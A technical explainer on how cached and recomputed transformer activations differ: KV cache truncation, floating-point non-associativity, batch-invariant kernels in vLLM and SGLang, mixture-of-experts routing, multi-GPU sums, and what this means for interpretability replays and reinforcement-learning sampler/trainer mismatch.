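The check compares text, so it doesn't guarantee that the activations are the same. Anthropic's technical guide *Preserved thinking* says that developers may remove blocks of reasoning from the start of a conversation and the later blocks will remain valid. But removing them changes the prefix of everything that follows, so the later blocks get new keys and values. The same is true when Anthropic's servers shorten a conversation, because the check is run on what the developer sent, not on the server's edited version.

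A conversation often fails the check after the developer's software shortens it. When a long conversation outgrows the context window, a common solution is to replace the oldest turns with a summary and keep the recent ones word for word. The reasoning in the recent turns then follows a prefix that the model had not seen when it wrote that reasoning. Anthropic recommends a simpler method, in which the software replaces the whole conversation with a summary and continues from there. Later positions then read only what the model computes from the summary, even about events from a minute earlier.

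### Keeping the cache after cutting the text

Processing the remaining text again after every cut takes a lot of computation. If a service drops the first 20,000 tokens of a 100,000-token conversation, the remaining text has a different beginning and is no longer an exact match for the old cache, so the software has to run prefill on 80,000 tokens. If the model rotates its keys, the software can avoid this by keeping the old entries for those tokens and rotating their keys back by 20,000 positions. This takes a little arithmetic per entry and doesn't require running the model.

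The kept entries are different from recomputed ones, because the model made them when it could still read the missing text. With r tokens cut from the front,

```
Kept:        F_l( W, x_1, ..., x_r, x_(r+1), ..., x_s )    with corrected keys
Recomputed:  F_l( W, x_(r+1), ..., x_s )
```

Deleted text can still affect the cache entries that remain. Suppose position 2 gives half of its attention in block 1 to position 1, which has a value of 4, and half to itself, with a value of 2. The output is 3, and block 2 computes position 2's keys and values from a state that includes this 3. If the software deletes position 1 and keeps the rest of the cache, later positions can still read keys and values that depend partly on the deleted 4. If it recomputes position 2 without position 1, the attention output is 2, and the new keys and values don't depend on the 4.

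In a conversation, "My sister Anna is a surgeon" might be deleted while "She is on call tonight" remains. If the cache is kept, its entries for "She" may still encode that she is Anna and that she is a surgeon. Recomputing the cache from the remaining text would remove that information. A kept cache can therefore hold information that is missing from the remaining text, although that information still follows from the weights and the original text. The same is true of a cache after eviction or with a sliding window.

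The kept entries are a better record than recomputed ones if a user wants to know why the model wrote something, because they are the states that helped to produce its replies. They are the wrong choice if the user deleted the passage to remove its influence, for example because it contained a password. The service would then have to recompute everything after the passage, and the model's replies might still repeat or hint at it. Keeping the old entries also makes a conversation hard to reproduce, since nobody can rebuild them from the remaining text.

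A cached segment can also lack information about its prefix. Suppose a company processes each of its documents once, stores the caches separately, and joins them as needed to answer a question. If the first document defines "the Supplier" as a certain firm and the second sets out what the Supplier owes, the second document's entries contain nothing about that firm, because the model processed that document alone. The model can still connect the two documents at a position in the question, but it has to start there and has only that position's blocks to finish. In ordinary prefill, it could have made the connection at the word "Supplier" in the second document and stored it for every later token.

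## How server load changes the arithmetic

In exact arithmetic, recomputing a text gives the same keys and values as the first run. Computers round the result of every addition, though, so the order of a sum matters. With three significant digits, for example:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  =  1000 + 4  =  1000      (1004 rounds to 1000)
1000 + (4 + 4)  =  1000 + 8  =  1010      (1008 rounds to 1010)
```

Models compute with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. This lets one format hold both very large and very small numbers, but adding a small number to a large one cuts off the small one's last digits. Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that the result depends on how the sum is grouped. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, demonstrates this with eight numbers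 whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results, all within 10^-16 of zero.

Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, where (256 + 1) + 1 is 256 but 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. In practice, the errors are smaller than this suggests. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains that the programs for matrix multiplication and attention commonly keep their running sums at 32 bits. But two 32-bit sums that differ in their last digit still become different 16-bit numbers if they lie on either side of a rounding boundary.

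### Identical input gives identical output

When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit, despite the parallel cores and the rounding. A popular explanation for why the order of addition changes is that a GPU's cores finish in random order, but that did not affect the results here. It can affect some GPU programs that use atomic adds, in which each core adds its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready, so the order of the sum can differ from run to run.

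A language model's forward pass normally contains no atomic adds. There are usually enough separate sums that each core can compute whole sums by itself. If there aren't, the program can split a sum of 100 numbers, for example, into five sums of 20 and combine the results in a fixed order. Atomic adds are more of a problem in training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes replacing them there with separate buffers that the software adds up in a fixed order.

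A server therefore produces exactly the same output if it receives the same requests at the same times and groups them the same way, but each user controls only their own requests.

### The same row in a larger batch

Servers process tokens from many requests together in a batch. During decoding, each request contributes one token per step, and the software adds new requests and removes finished ones between steps. The batch size therefore depends on how many other people are using the server.

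Mathematically, the other requests make no difference, because each token has its own row in the calculation. But the GPU programs for single operations, called kernels, choose their order of summation according to the number of rows. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a row of four numbers and a GPU with two cores. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it so that both cores have work. If there are four rows, each core adds up whole rows. With the numbers 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and three significant digits, the results are:

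```
Alone:                   (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4)  =  1000 + 8  =  1010
With three other rows:   ((1000 + 4) + 4) + 4               =  1000
```

The exact sum is 1012. This kernel is not batch-invariant, meaning that the other rows in the batch can change the bits of a row's result.

Thinking Machines Lab found the same behaviour in an ordinary matrix multiplication. Multiplying one row by a matrix gave a different result from multiplying 2,048 rows by the same matrix and taking the first row. The largest difference was 1,669, which is small relative to the running totals. The test used numbers of up to 1,000, so those totals could reach about a billion before later terms cancelled most of it. Each calculation gave exactly the same result from run to run.

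A server can therefore be deterministic for its operator but unpredictable for each user. This can also happen on other processors, because batch size varies there too.

### Normalisation and matrix multiplication

Three operations in a transformer involve long sums, namely normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Normalisation is the easiest to make batch-invariant. To compute the root mean square of a state vector, a kernel adds up the squares of all its entries. With many tokens in the batch, the kernel can give each core whole vectors. With only a few tokens, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each vector among several cores, which changes the order of addition. A batch-invariant kernel can avoid this change by never splitting vectors. This makes it slower for small batches, but they finish quickly anyway.

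In a matrix multiplication, each core computes a rectangular tile of the output. A 1,024 by 1,024 output has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy. Kernels therefore often split the sums for each tile among several cores, which is called split-K. For small batches, they may also switch to different hardware instructions, which can add numbers in a different order internally.

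The remedy is to use one tile size and one instruction for every batch. This made Thinking Machines Lab's kernel about 20 percent slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library, but the loss depends a lot on the matrices and the hardware. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested the lab's kernel on the last matrix of the feed-forward step in Llama 3.1 8B and found it 63 percent slower than cuBLAS at peak speed.

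### Attention and the cache

Attention adds up values across positions, so the order can also depend on how the server divides a single text. Suppose 80 positions are already in the cache and the model processes 48 new ones, with a kernel that works through keys and values in blocks of 32 positions. (These blocks are groups of positions, not layers of the model.) Some kernels handle the cached and new entries separately:

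```
Separately:   32 + 32 + 16  and  32 + 16     →  five blocks
Together:     32 + 32 + 32 + 32              →  four blocks
```

If the cache is lost and the server recomputes all 128 positions at once, it needs four blocks where the original run needed five. The attention outputs can then differ in their last digits. These outputs go into the residual stream, so the keys and values of all higher layers can differ too, even if the server never had another user. To prevent this, the software can write the new keys and values into the cache first, so the kernel reads a single continuous list.

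During decoding, each request has only one new query, which may have to read a very long list of keys and values. If there are few requests, the kernel splits each list among the cores to keep them busy (split-KV). The usual method divides the list evenly, so 1,000 positions become four pieces of 250, or eight of 125 if more cores are free.

Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, because a fixed number would still let the boundaries move as the list grows. With four pieces, the boundaries come after positions 250, 500 and 750 when the model decodes the 1,000th token. If a server later recomputes that token together with the 200 that follow it, the list has 1,200 entries and the boundaries come after 300, 600 and 900. With a fixed size of 256, the first 1,000 positions form three pieces of 256 and one of 232, and the boundaries stay at 256, 512 and 768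 however long the list becomes.

The software that schedules requests has to keep to these boundaries too. SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, processes long prompts in chunks of limited size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example with two 6,000-token prompts, a chunk limit of 8,192 tokens, and a fixed piece size of 2,048. Normally, SGLang would fill the first chunk with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. This would split the second prompt's second piece at a point that depends on the length of the first prompt. In deterministic mode, SGLang includes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next chunk.

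*DeepSeek-V4* describes a different approach that uses two attention kernels. The first processes each sequence on a single core. The second uses several cores for the last few sequences, when some cores would otherwise be idle, but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. DeepSeek, the developer, describes the overhead as negligible.

### One prompt, 1,000 answers

To test how much this matters, Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. With greedy decoding, the answers should have been identical, but the model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

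All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later.

Greedy decoding hides most rounding differences because the most probable token usually leads by a wide margin. But neighbouring bfloat16 numbers around 20 are 0.125 apart, so if the software rounds the logits to this format, one rounding step can reverse the order of two close candidates. Once a different token is chosen, all later positions read different text, so their computations differ by more than rounding.

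Gond and colleagues saw the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then sent the same requests to a server that batched them as they arrived. Most answers matched for the first few hundred tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, another usually followed almost immediately.

These changes do not necessarily make the answers worse. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, again with greedy decoding. On 790 problems the text changed with the load, and on 33 the final answer changed, but overall accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. For Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the answer on 16.

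With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This is strong evidence for the post's explanation, since random timing between cores would still have caused differences. Thinking Machines Lab also used these kernels in a reinforcement-learning test.

### The cost of a fixed order

In a separate speed test, Thinking Machines Lab used vLLM, another open-source serving program, to generate 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with vLLM's standard settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with the same version with an improved attention kernel.

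Others have since measured slowdowns from about 25 percent to tenfold. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang with two of its attention kernels. The larger figures come from research on faster methods. Zhao and colleagues measured a single decoding step for 32 requests, which took 19.4 milliseconds normally and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. They proposed keeping the fast kernels and fixing the batch size instead. Most kernels treat all rows in a batch of a given size alike, so CoRun pads every decoding batch to the same size with empty rows and processes each prompt by itself. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch.

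Xin and colleagues start from the observation that many fast kernels already are batch-invariant. The batch affects the result because the serving software uses its size to choose between kernels and their settings. Detent fixes these choices before the server starts, after tuning them for the expected traffic. The following table gives each method's time relative to the normal mode in the same test:

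| Measured by | Test | Batch-invariant kernels | Proposed alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers | 1.6 | |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, 256 requests | 1.2 to 1.5 | |
| *BlockLock* | Qwen3-8B and 14B in vLLM | More than 2 | 1.05 to 1.07 |
| Zhao and colleagues | One decoding step, 32 requests | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, SGLang | 1.6 to 6.3 | 1.01 to 1.22 |
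| Xin and colleagues | The same models, vLLM | 2.8 to 10.3 | 1.01 to 1.22 |

The highest figures overstate how much time the arithmetic takes. Xin and colleagues sent requests at rates suited to the normal mode, and the slower modes sometimes couldn't keep up, so requests had to wait. When they matched the load to each system's capacity, two of the worst cases took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. Detent's own figures depend on traffic being as expected. With settings tuned for a different kind of traffic, one test took more than four times as long.

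One user's request can also slow down everyone else's. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, SGLang used slower kernels for the whole batch, and the rate fell to about 415. Their method, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels, then checks them in groups of fixed size. It checks only the requests that need deterministic answers. If a token differs from the check, the software goes back to that point. More than half of the requests finished without a correction.

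### Support in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and SGLang both offer a batch-invariant mode, which operators have to switch on. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested vLLM's initial code on their own machines and found that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant, though they didn't test the model for which the developers had claimed success. In Xin and colleagues' tests about a year later, both modes passed every applicable check on two larger models, including checks that changed the other requests in the batch or moved a request to a different row. With standard settings, vLLM failed 19 of 24 checks on Llama 3.1 70B, and SGLang failed 9 of 26.

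By late 2026, vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as beta but listed a wide range of tested models, including DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. It covered NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, whereas an earlier version of the page required recent NVIDIA GPUs such as the H100. A separate edition covers two generations of Huawei's Ascend processors.

Prefix caching, the reuse of stored entries between requests, is a weaker point, and it is also where cached and recomputed entries are most often substituted for each other. In August 2026, vLLM's public task list, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), still listed support for prefix caching as open, along with speculative decoding and a 4-bit number format. The list may have been out of date, since it also included AMD support. Xin and colleagues found no failures in vLLM with prefix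 caching on, but their test prompts were too short to exercise it fully. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, its deterministic mode supports prefix caching with several attention kernels, but not with FlashInfer.

Some 8-bit formats create a problem that fixing the order of addition cannot solve. The software may scale all numbers in a batch by one factor, chosen to suit the largest, before rounding them. An unusually large activation in one user's request can then change the rounding in the other requests in the batch. Xin and colleagues note that batch-invariant serving needs a separate factor for each token, or one fixed in advance.

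At temperatures above zero, the random draws must also be repeatable. SGLang ties them to a seed for each request. Even so, Xin and colleagues found that a request's sampled text changed when another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule, but not when all requests sampled by temperature alone.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward step contains many networks, called experts. A small router scores them for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process that token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts.

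Rounding can have a much larger effect in a mixture-of-experts layer than in an ordinary feed-forward step. If the last expert chosen and the first one left out have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can swap them. The token then goes through a network with different weights, and the result may change by far more than a rounding error. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes the mismatch between training and generation much worse in mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-235B is one of these models, so some of the 80 different texts about Feynman may have started with a swapped expert.

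The kernels that run the experts add to the problem, because the standard software chooses their settings from a table based on the number of tokens in the batch. When SGLang introduced its deterministic mode in 2025, it supported only models without experts. SGLang and vLLM now each use one fixed configuration, and vLLM accepts only expert kernels known to be batch-invariant. Routing needs no correction once every earlier step is batch-invariant, because the router then receives exactly the same numbers and gives the same scores.

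*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the issue by running the whole model in integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers fit in the available memory, so the model always picks the same expert in a near tie, even on different machines.

### Several GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs that each hold part of every weight matrix, an arrangement called tensor parallelism. Some matrices are split so that each GPU computes complete output entries, which doesn't change any sums. Others, such as the output matrix of attention and the second matrix of the feed-forward step, are split so that each GPU computes only part of every sum, and the GPUs then have to add their partial results.

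In the example with 1000, 4, 4 and 4, one GPU adding in order gets 1000. Two GPUs with two numbers each get 1000 and 8, which add up to 1010 after rounding. Here, the grouping changes with the number of GPUs, even if each GPU uses batch-invariant kernels.

Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one, two, four and eight GPUs, using the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The outputs differed between all four setups, and accuracy varied by more than 4 percentage points. That is only slightly more than one of the 30 problems, so it is better evidence that answers changed than that any setup is more accurate. Their solution is to add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, keeping the same pairs whether the numbers are on one GPU or several.

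With a constant number of GPUs, adding the partial results in a fixed order is enough. LMSYS could guarantee this for only one or two GPUs in 2025, but Xin and colleagues found the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM batch-invariant on four. The vLLM version they tested used a restricted method for these additions. The current documentation describes a different method, also with a fixed order, so their overhead figures for vLLM may be out of date. In vLLM, the method may still depend on batch size when the size of the data exchanged between GPUs isn't a multiple of 16 bytes, but none of the models on its tested list has this problem.

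A conversation that moves to another server can get different cache entries even if both servers run in batch-invariant mode. CoRun's guarantee explicitly excludes changes in hardware, software version, number format and number of GPUs, and Detent also requires these settings to stay fixed.

### Repeatable answers and rebuilt caches

A system can repeat its answers exactly without being able to rebuild its cache exactly. CoRun processes prompts one at a time at their natural length, and generated tokens in batches of a fixed size. If a user sends the same prompt again, every token goes through the same sequence of additions, so the answer is the same. But if the server loses the cache and recomputes it from the finished conversation, it processes the generated tokens as part of the prompt. Their keys and values then come from a different kernel configuration and may differ from the originals.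 Gond and colleagues also allow prefill and decoding to use different orders of addition, since each token only has to be processed the same way every time the request is run.

Thinking Machines Lab sets a stricter requirement for attention. It must add the terms for the 1,000th token in the same order whether the cache holds the other 999 positions or none. vLLM's developers test whether decoding and prefill agree, but skip this test for one small Granite model that combines experts with sliding windows, because its window sizes differ between layers.

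Full agreement is possible on larger models. Xin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B each generate 512 answers with Detent, then ran the models over the finished texts. The probabilities of the generated tokens matched to the last bit. Throughput with Detent was 13 to 16 percent lower than with the standard settings.

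## How far cached and recomputed activations differ in practice

With ordinary kernels, a server that rebuilds a cache adds some numbers in a different order than it did the first time. Two preprints from 2026 seem to disagree about how much this matters. In March, Qasim and colleagues reported that keys and values rebuilt from the residual stream matched the cached ones to the last bit, and that six models generated the same text with and without a cache. In April, Chodavarapu and Xu reported in *The Illusion of Equivalence* that the text differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs they compared.

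### Repeating one projection

Qasim and colleagues ran a model once and saved each block's cached keys and values, along with the residual stream h(s,l−1) that entered the block. They then normalised the saved residual vector, multiplied it by the key and value matrices, and compared the results with the cached keys and values. In the five models with ordinary attention, the difference was exactly zero in every number format they tried.

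This result was almost guaranteed, because the saved vector already contains all the rounding from the first run and only one projection is repeated. In the earlier example of a sum that comes to 1010 or 1000 depending on the batch, the cached and rebuilt keys would both start from the same saved 1010. The test confirms that keys and values contain nothing beyond what is in the residual stream, which already follows from their formulas. It doesn't show that a second run over the text would produce the same residual stream. The paper's proof also assumes that both computations use the same order of operations.

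Their generation test did compare the cache with recomputation from the text. Each of the six models answered the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in simple terms" with 30 tokens, using greedy decoding. One run used the cache, and the other processed the whole text again for every new token. The two runs produced the same 30 tokens in every model.

This test covered only 180 tokens from one prompt, on one Apple M3 Max chip, with models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. If each token had a 1 percent chance of changing, all 180 would still match about 16 percent of the time. Tokens can also match when the caches that produced them differ slightly. Qasim and colleagues also found full matches over 250 tokens, but in those runs the software rebuilt old entries from saved residual vectors, as in the first test.

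One of their results does show a large difference. Without a cache, Gemma 3-4B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how a passage continues, fell from 49.2 to 25.0 percent, which is close to guessing. The drop came from their simple recomputation method, not from rounding. The method didn't apply the position codes and masks that the model's sliding-window layers need, so it computed something different from the original model.

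### One stored vector for all blocks

Qasim and colleagues propose saving memory by replacing old keys and values with one residual vector per token, from which the software can rebuild them for every block. For Gemma 3-4B, the vector takes 5 KiB per token, compared with 136 KiB for the keys and values.

A single stored vector can't supply every block's keys and values with one projection per block, because each block computes them from a different vector. If the software keeps only h(s,9), it can get k(s,10) with one projection. To get k(s,20), it first has to run blocks 10 to 19 at position s, which requires the keys and values of all earlier positions in those blocks. It can't recover the keys and values for blocks 1 to 9, since the model has no way to run backwards. The embedding h(s,0) would be enough for every block, but keeping it amounts to keeping the token and processing the whole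 text again.

The paper's pseudocode avoids this problem by storing a separate vector for every block. Rebuilding then takes one projection per block, as the paper claims, but five of the six models would no longer save memory. The vectors for Gemma's 34 blocks would take 170 KiB per token, more than the keys and values they replace. By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-1.5B would need 84 KiB per token, compared with 28 KiB for its keys and values. Only Qwen3-0.6B would still save memory, because its keys and values together are wider than its residual stream.

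The reported speed has the same weakness. Qasim and colleagues found that rebuilding the cache entries of 500 tokens took as little as a fifth of the time needed to read them from memory, but they timed only the projections from vectors that were already available, not the blocks in between.

### Different text in every pair

Chodavarapu and Xu compared the same two ways of generating text as Qasim and colleagues' second test, but on a much larger scale. They ran Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B on 700 school maths problems, with three decoding methods and five random seeds each, and generated up to 128 tokens per text. The two texts in every pair differed, although the models ran in FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds eight times more finely than bfloat16.

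The number of pairs overstates the evidence somewhat. Seeds have no effect on greedy decoding, so the 10,500 greedy pairs contain at most 2,100 different comparisons. The differences are also far too large to come from rounding, which is a more serious problem.

The average KL divergence between the two runs' predictions was 10.7 to 12.8 nats, depending on the model and decoding method. If one run were certain of the next token and the other gave all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, the divergence would be the natural logarithm of 32,000, or about 10.4 nats. To cause a divergence this large, rounding would have to make a typical prediction about as uninformative as a random guess.

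Part of the explanation may be that once two runs generate different tokens, they are continuing different texts. In at least half of the pairs, the first generated token already differed, so nearly all the later comparisons could reflect different words rather than different arithmetic. The same problem affects the comparison of internal states, which comes from the second generation step, when many of the runs had probably received different tokens as input. After the first block, the cosine similarity between the two runs' states was 0.015 for Mistral, 0.49 for Llama 2 and 0.85 for Gemma, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

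The early differences are hard to explain because Chodavarapu and Xu report that both methods produced identical states for the prompt. The first generated token depends only on those states, so greedy decoding should have chosen the same first token with both methods. A comparison misaligned by one token would show early differences, unrelated states and a very large divergence. The paper doesn't establish that this happened, but such an error would fit the results better than rounding does.

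Accuracy was also very low, at 1.1 to 6.6 percent, which Chodavarapu and Xu attribute to the 128-token limit and the format of their prompts. That may explain the low accuracy, but not why Mistral, under greedy decoding, solved 6.6 percent of the problems with a cache and 2.0 percent without one. There is no obvious reason why rounding would favour correct answers.

The controlled test gives more plausible results. On 600 problems per model, with 32 generated tokens each, the average divergence in FP16 was 0.11 to 0.12 nats, and about 1 percent of the token choices flipped. In 32-bit arithmetic, the divergence was below 3 × 10^-8 nats and no choices flipped. If each token had an independent 1 percent chance of flipping, about 72 percent of 128-token texts would contain a flip, so even these results don't imply that every pair would differ.

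The paper reports that 32-bit arithmetic reduces the divergence by more than eight orders of magnitude, but that figure compares the 10 nats from the main experiment with the 32-bit result from the controlled test. Within the controlled test, the divergence falls by a factor of about four million, which still supports the conclusion that limited precision causes the flips. The claim that cached and uncached runs always produce different text needs better evidence.

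### Live and rebuilt caches on 200 questions

Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, made a cleaner comparison by holding the text fixed. The model, a 14-billion-parameter descendant of Qwen2.5, writes three separate lines of reasoning, merges them and then answers. Lorup stopped it just before the merge on 200 difficult science questions, when each text was 1,025 to 5,080 tokens long. One copy of the model then continued from its live cache, and another from a cache rebuilt by a single prefill of the same tokens. Both used greedy decoding.

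In a second experiment, Lorup reused the same 200 texts in bfloat16 and in 32-bit arithmetic, and built one of the two caches token by token to imitate ordinary generation:

| Token-by-token cache compared with prefill | bfloat16 | 32-bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical caches | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Median difference between caches | 1.2% | 0.0004% |
| Different next token | 0 | 0 |
| Different continuation | 166 | 0 |
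| Different final answer | 49 | 0 |
| Correct with only one of the caches | 20 | 0 |

These bfloat16 results matched those of the first experiment with the live caches. In that experiment, the continuations that diverged did so after a median of 88 tokens. This is consistent with Qasim and colleagues' 30 matching tokens, since their test was probably too short to find most such differences.

The next token agreed in all 200 cases, so checking that token alone would have revealed no problem. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues that reusing a stored cache should produce the same tokens as a new prefill and that rounding changes the logits negligibly. Lorup's results suggest that small changes to the logits can still matter over a long continuation.

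The differences didn't make the model noticeably less accurate. It answered 93 questions correctly from the live caches and 95 from the rebuilt ones, because nearly as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

To test whether the cache was responsible for the difference, Lorup swapped only the keys and values of all 48 layers between the two versions. Each run then produced the text that the other had produced before the swap, in all 24 diverging cases selected for this test and in all 43 diverging cases with a later version of the model. Chodavarapu and Xu had inferred the cache's role from failed interventions on the residual stream and had proposed a direct swap as the next step.

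Recomputation can reproduce the live cache exactly. In 12 new runs, Lorup rebuilt the cache by processing the text one token at a time, and every number matched. The order of processing determined whether the caches matched, although the experiments don't show which operation was responsible. They also cover only one unusual model family on one type of GPU.

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) found a similar gap. Depending on the setup, resuming from the stored cache reproduced the probability of a chosen token to the last bit in 61 to 94 percent of tests, while processing the text again did so in only 2.6 to 5.7 percent. The gap disappeared with batch-invariant kernels, so Chodavarapu and Xu's statement that 32-bit arithmetic is the only current remedy is too strong.

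### Near ties

Even an error of about 1 percent in the cache usually changes a word only near a tie. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a flip. Let z(1) be the highest logit in the first run and z(v) the logit of some other token. If the second run changes these logits by e(1) and e(v), then v overtakes the first token when

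```
e(v) − e(1)  >  z(1) − z(v)
```

The left side is the difference between two errors, and the right side is the lead. An error that raises both logits equally has no effect, however large.

Du and colleagues ran the same models in bfloat16 and FP16. Changing the format disturbs the calculation more than rebuilding a cache does, because it also rounds the weights differently. But for any two runs, the top token stays the same unless another token's logit gains on it by more than its lead. In TinyLlama-1.1B, a logit typically changed by about 0.026. If the changes to two tokens' logits are roughly independent, the gap between them typically changes by about 0.037. A change of that size could reverse a lead of 0.01 but not a lead of 5.

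The two formats produced different texts for 59 of 100 school maths problems. In 30 of those 59, the two best tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16 at the first difference. Where the texts were identical, the best token's median lead over the second was about 5.9 at the position used for comparison. The errors inside the model were no larger when the texts differed. The distance between the two runs' states in the last block averaged 1.02 for those problems and 1.14 for the problems with identical texts.

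In 29 of the 59 cases, the lead was at least 0.001, the threshold Du and colleagues used to identify a near tie. They attribute these flips to errors built up in earlier blocks. But 0.001 is much smaller than the typical difference of 0.037 between two errors, so some of these cases may also have been close. The average lead in the whole diverging group was 0.039.

*Leyline* (2026) found the same pattern when editing caches in bfloat16. The edited and rebuilt caches led to different tokens only when the top token's lead over the runner-up was smaller than the precision of the stored numbers, and the differences favoured neither version.

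Digits were eight times as common among the flipped tokens as their frequency would predict, and a flipped digit can make a calculation wrong. Cached and recomputed outputs matched 10 to 15 percentage points less often for models trained to reason at length than for instruction-tuned models of the same size. Du and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning models' less certain intermediate steps. Longer texts also contain more chances for a flip.

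Average scores can hide these changes. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 problems in one format and 28 in the other, but it solved 19 of them in only one format. On programming tasks, the same model's two outputs were identical for only 26.2 percent of problems, but the programs either both passed or both failed on 97.6 percent.

### What a replay can get wrong

Researchers who want to know why a model wrote something often run it again over the finished text and examine the activations. A near tie can lead them to the wrong explanation. Suppose a model continued "The shop closes on" with "Monday" under greedy decoding, and the replay adds the numbers in a different order:

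| | Logit of "Monday" | Logit of "Sunday" | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original run | 8.02 | 8.00 | "Monday" |
| Replay | 8.00 | 8.01 | "Sunday" |

In the replay, the model seems to rank "Sunday" first, but the text contains "Monday". The software didn't draw "Monday" at random and nobody inserted it, though a researcher might conclude either from the mismatch. If the researcher then traces which attention heads put "Sunday" ahead, they will be explaining a result that didn't occur in the original run.

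The replay would still show correctly why the two days were far ahead of all other words and why they were almost equal. It couldn't show what settled the choice between them, because that was a rounding error in the original calculation, which no longer exists.

With random sampling, it matters less which day ranks first. If only the two days are possible, the probability of "Monday" is about 50.5 percent in the original run and 49.8 percent in the replay. The same random number would select a different day in less than 1 percent of draws. But the researcher would need the original random number to explain the choice, and the cache doesn't contain it.

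A replay that reads the recorded words stays close to the original, because every position follows the same text even if the replay ranks a different token first. If the replay generates its own continuation, a single change in the top-ranked token makes the text diverge. Lorup ran into this problem in an earlier study of how a model learns to reason. The replays turned out to diverge from the live runs, so the evidence they had given that training was failing at the merging stage no longer applied to the original system.

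The effect can also distort estimates of how much a single word contributed to an outcome. One way to estimate this is to change the word, let the model continue several times, and count how often it still succeeds. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, estimates from reprocessed text disagreed with estimates from the stored cache in 33.8 percent of 636 cases with Qwen2.5-7B. Two sets of estimates from the stored cache disagreed in 15.1 percent, so reprocessing accounted for only part of the disagreement. The estimate changed sign in 3.9 percent of cases with reprocessing and 1.1 percent without it.

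Repeating the replay does not reveal the error. Lorup's rebuilt caches were identical every time, so an experimenter without the live cache would have seen stable results. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) therefore measures both how often repeated prefills agree with each other and how often they agree with a cache built in another way. It attributes disagreement to the other method only when it exceeds the variation between repeated prefills.

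All of this assumes that the replay uses the complete text. In one test in *Leyline*, the software replaced the calculation 25+9=34 with a short placeholder. The model still answered 34 from a cache that reflected the calculation, but it answered 0 from a cache rebuilt from the shortened text.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning often requires a replay at every step. A fast serving program, the sampler, generates answers. A separate training program then processes the finished answers to calculate each token's probability, and adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. The simplest form of this method assumes that both programs assign the same probabilities. If they don't, the training program is using text that a slightly different model wrote.

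A common correction is importance weighting, which multiplies a token's influence on the update by

```
probability according to the trainer / probability according to the sampler
```

A token with a probability of 0.40 in the sampler and 0.38 in the trainer gets a weight of 0.95. Tokens that are more probable in the sampler than in the trainer therefore count for less.

To see whether the mismatch matters, Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen2.5-VL model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens:

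| Training run | Divergence between sampler and trainer | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | Large spike late in training | Collapsed |
| Importance weighting | About 0.001, with occasional spikes | Rose smoothly |
| Identical arithmetic | 0 | Rose smoothly |

For the third run, the lab used its batch-invariant kernels and changed the training program so that both programs produced the same bits.

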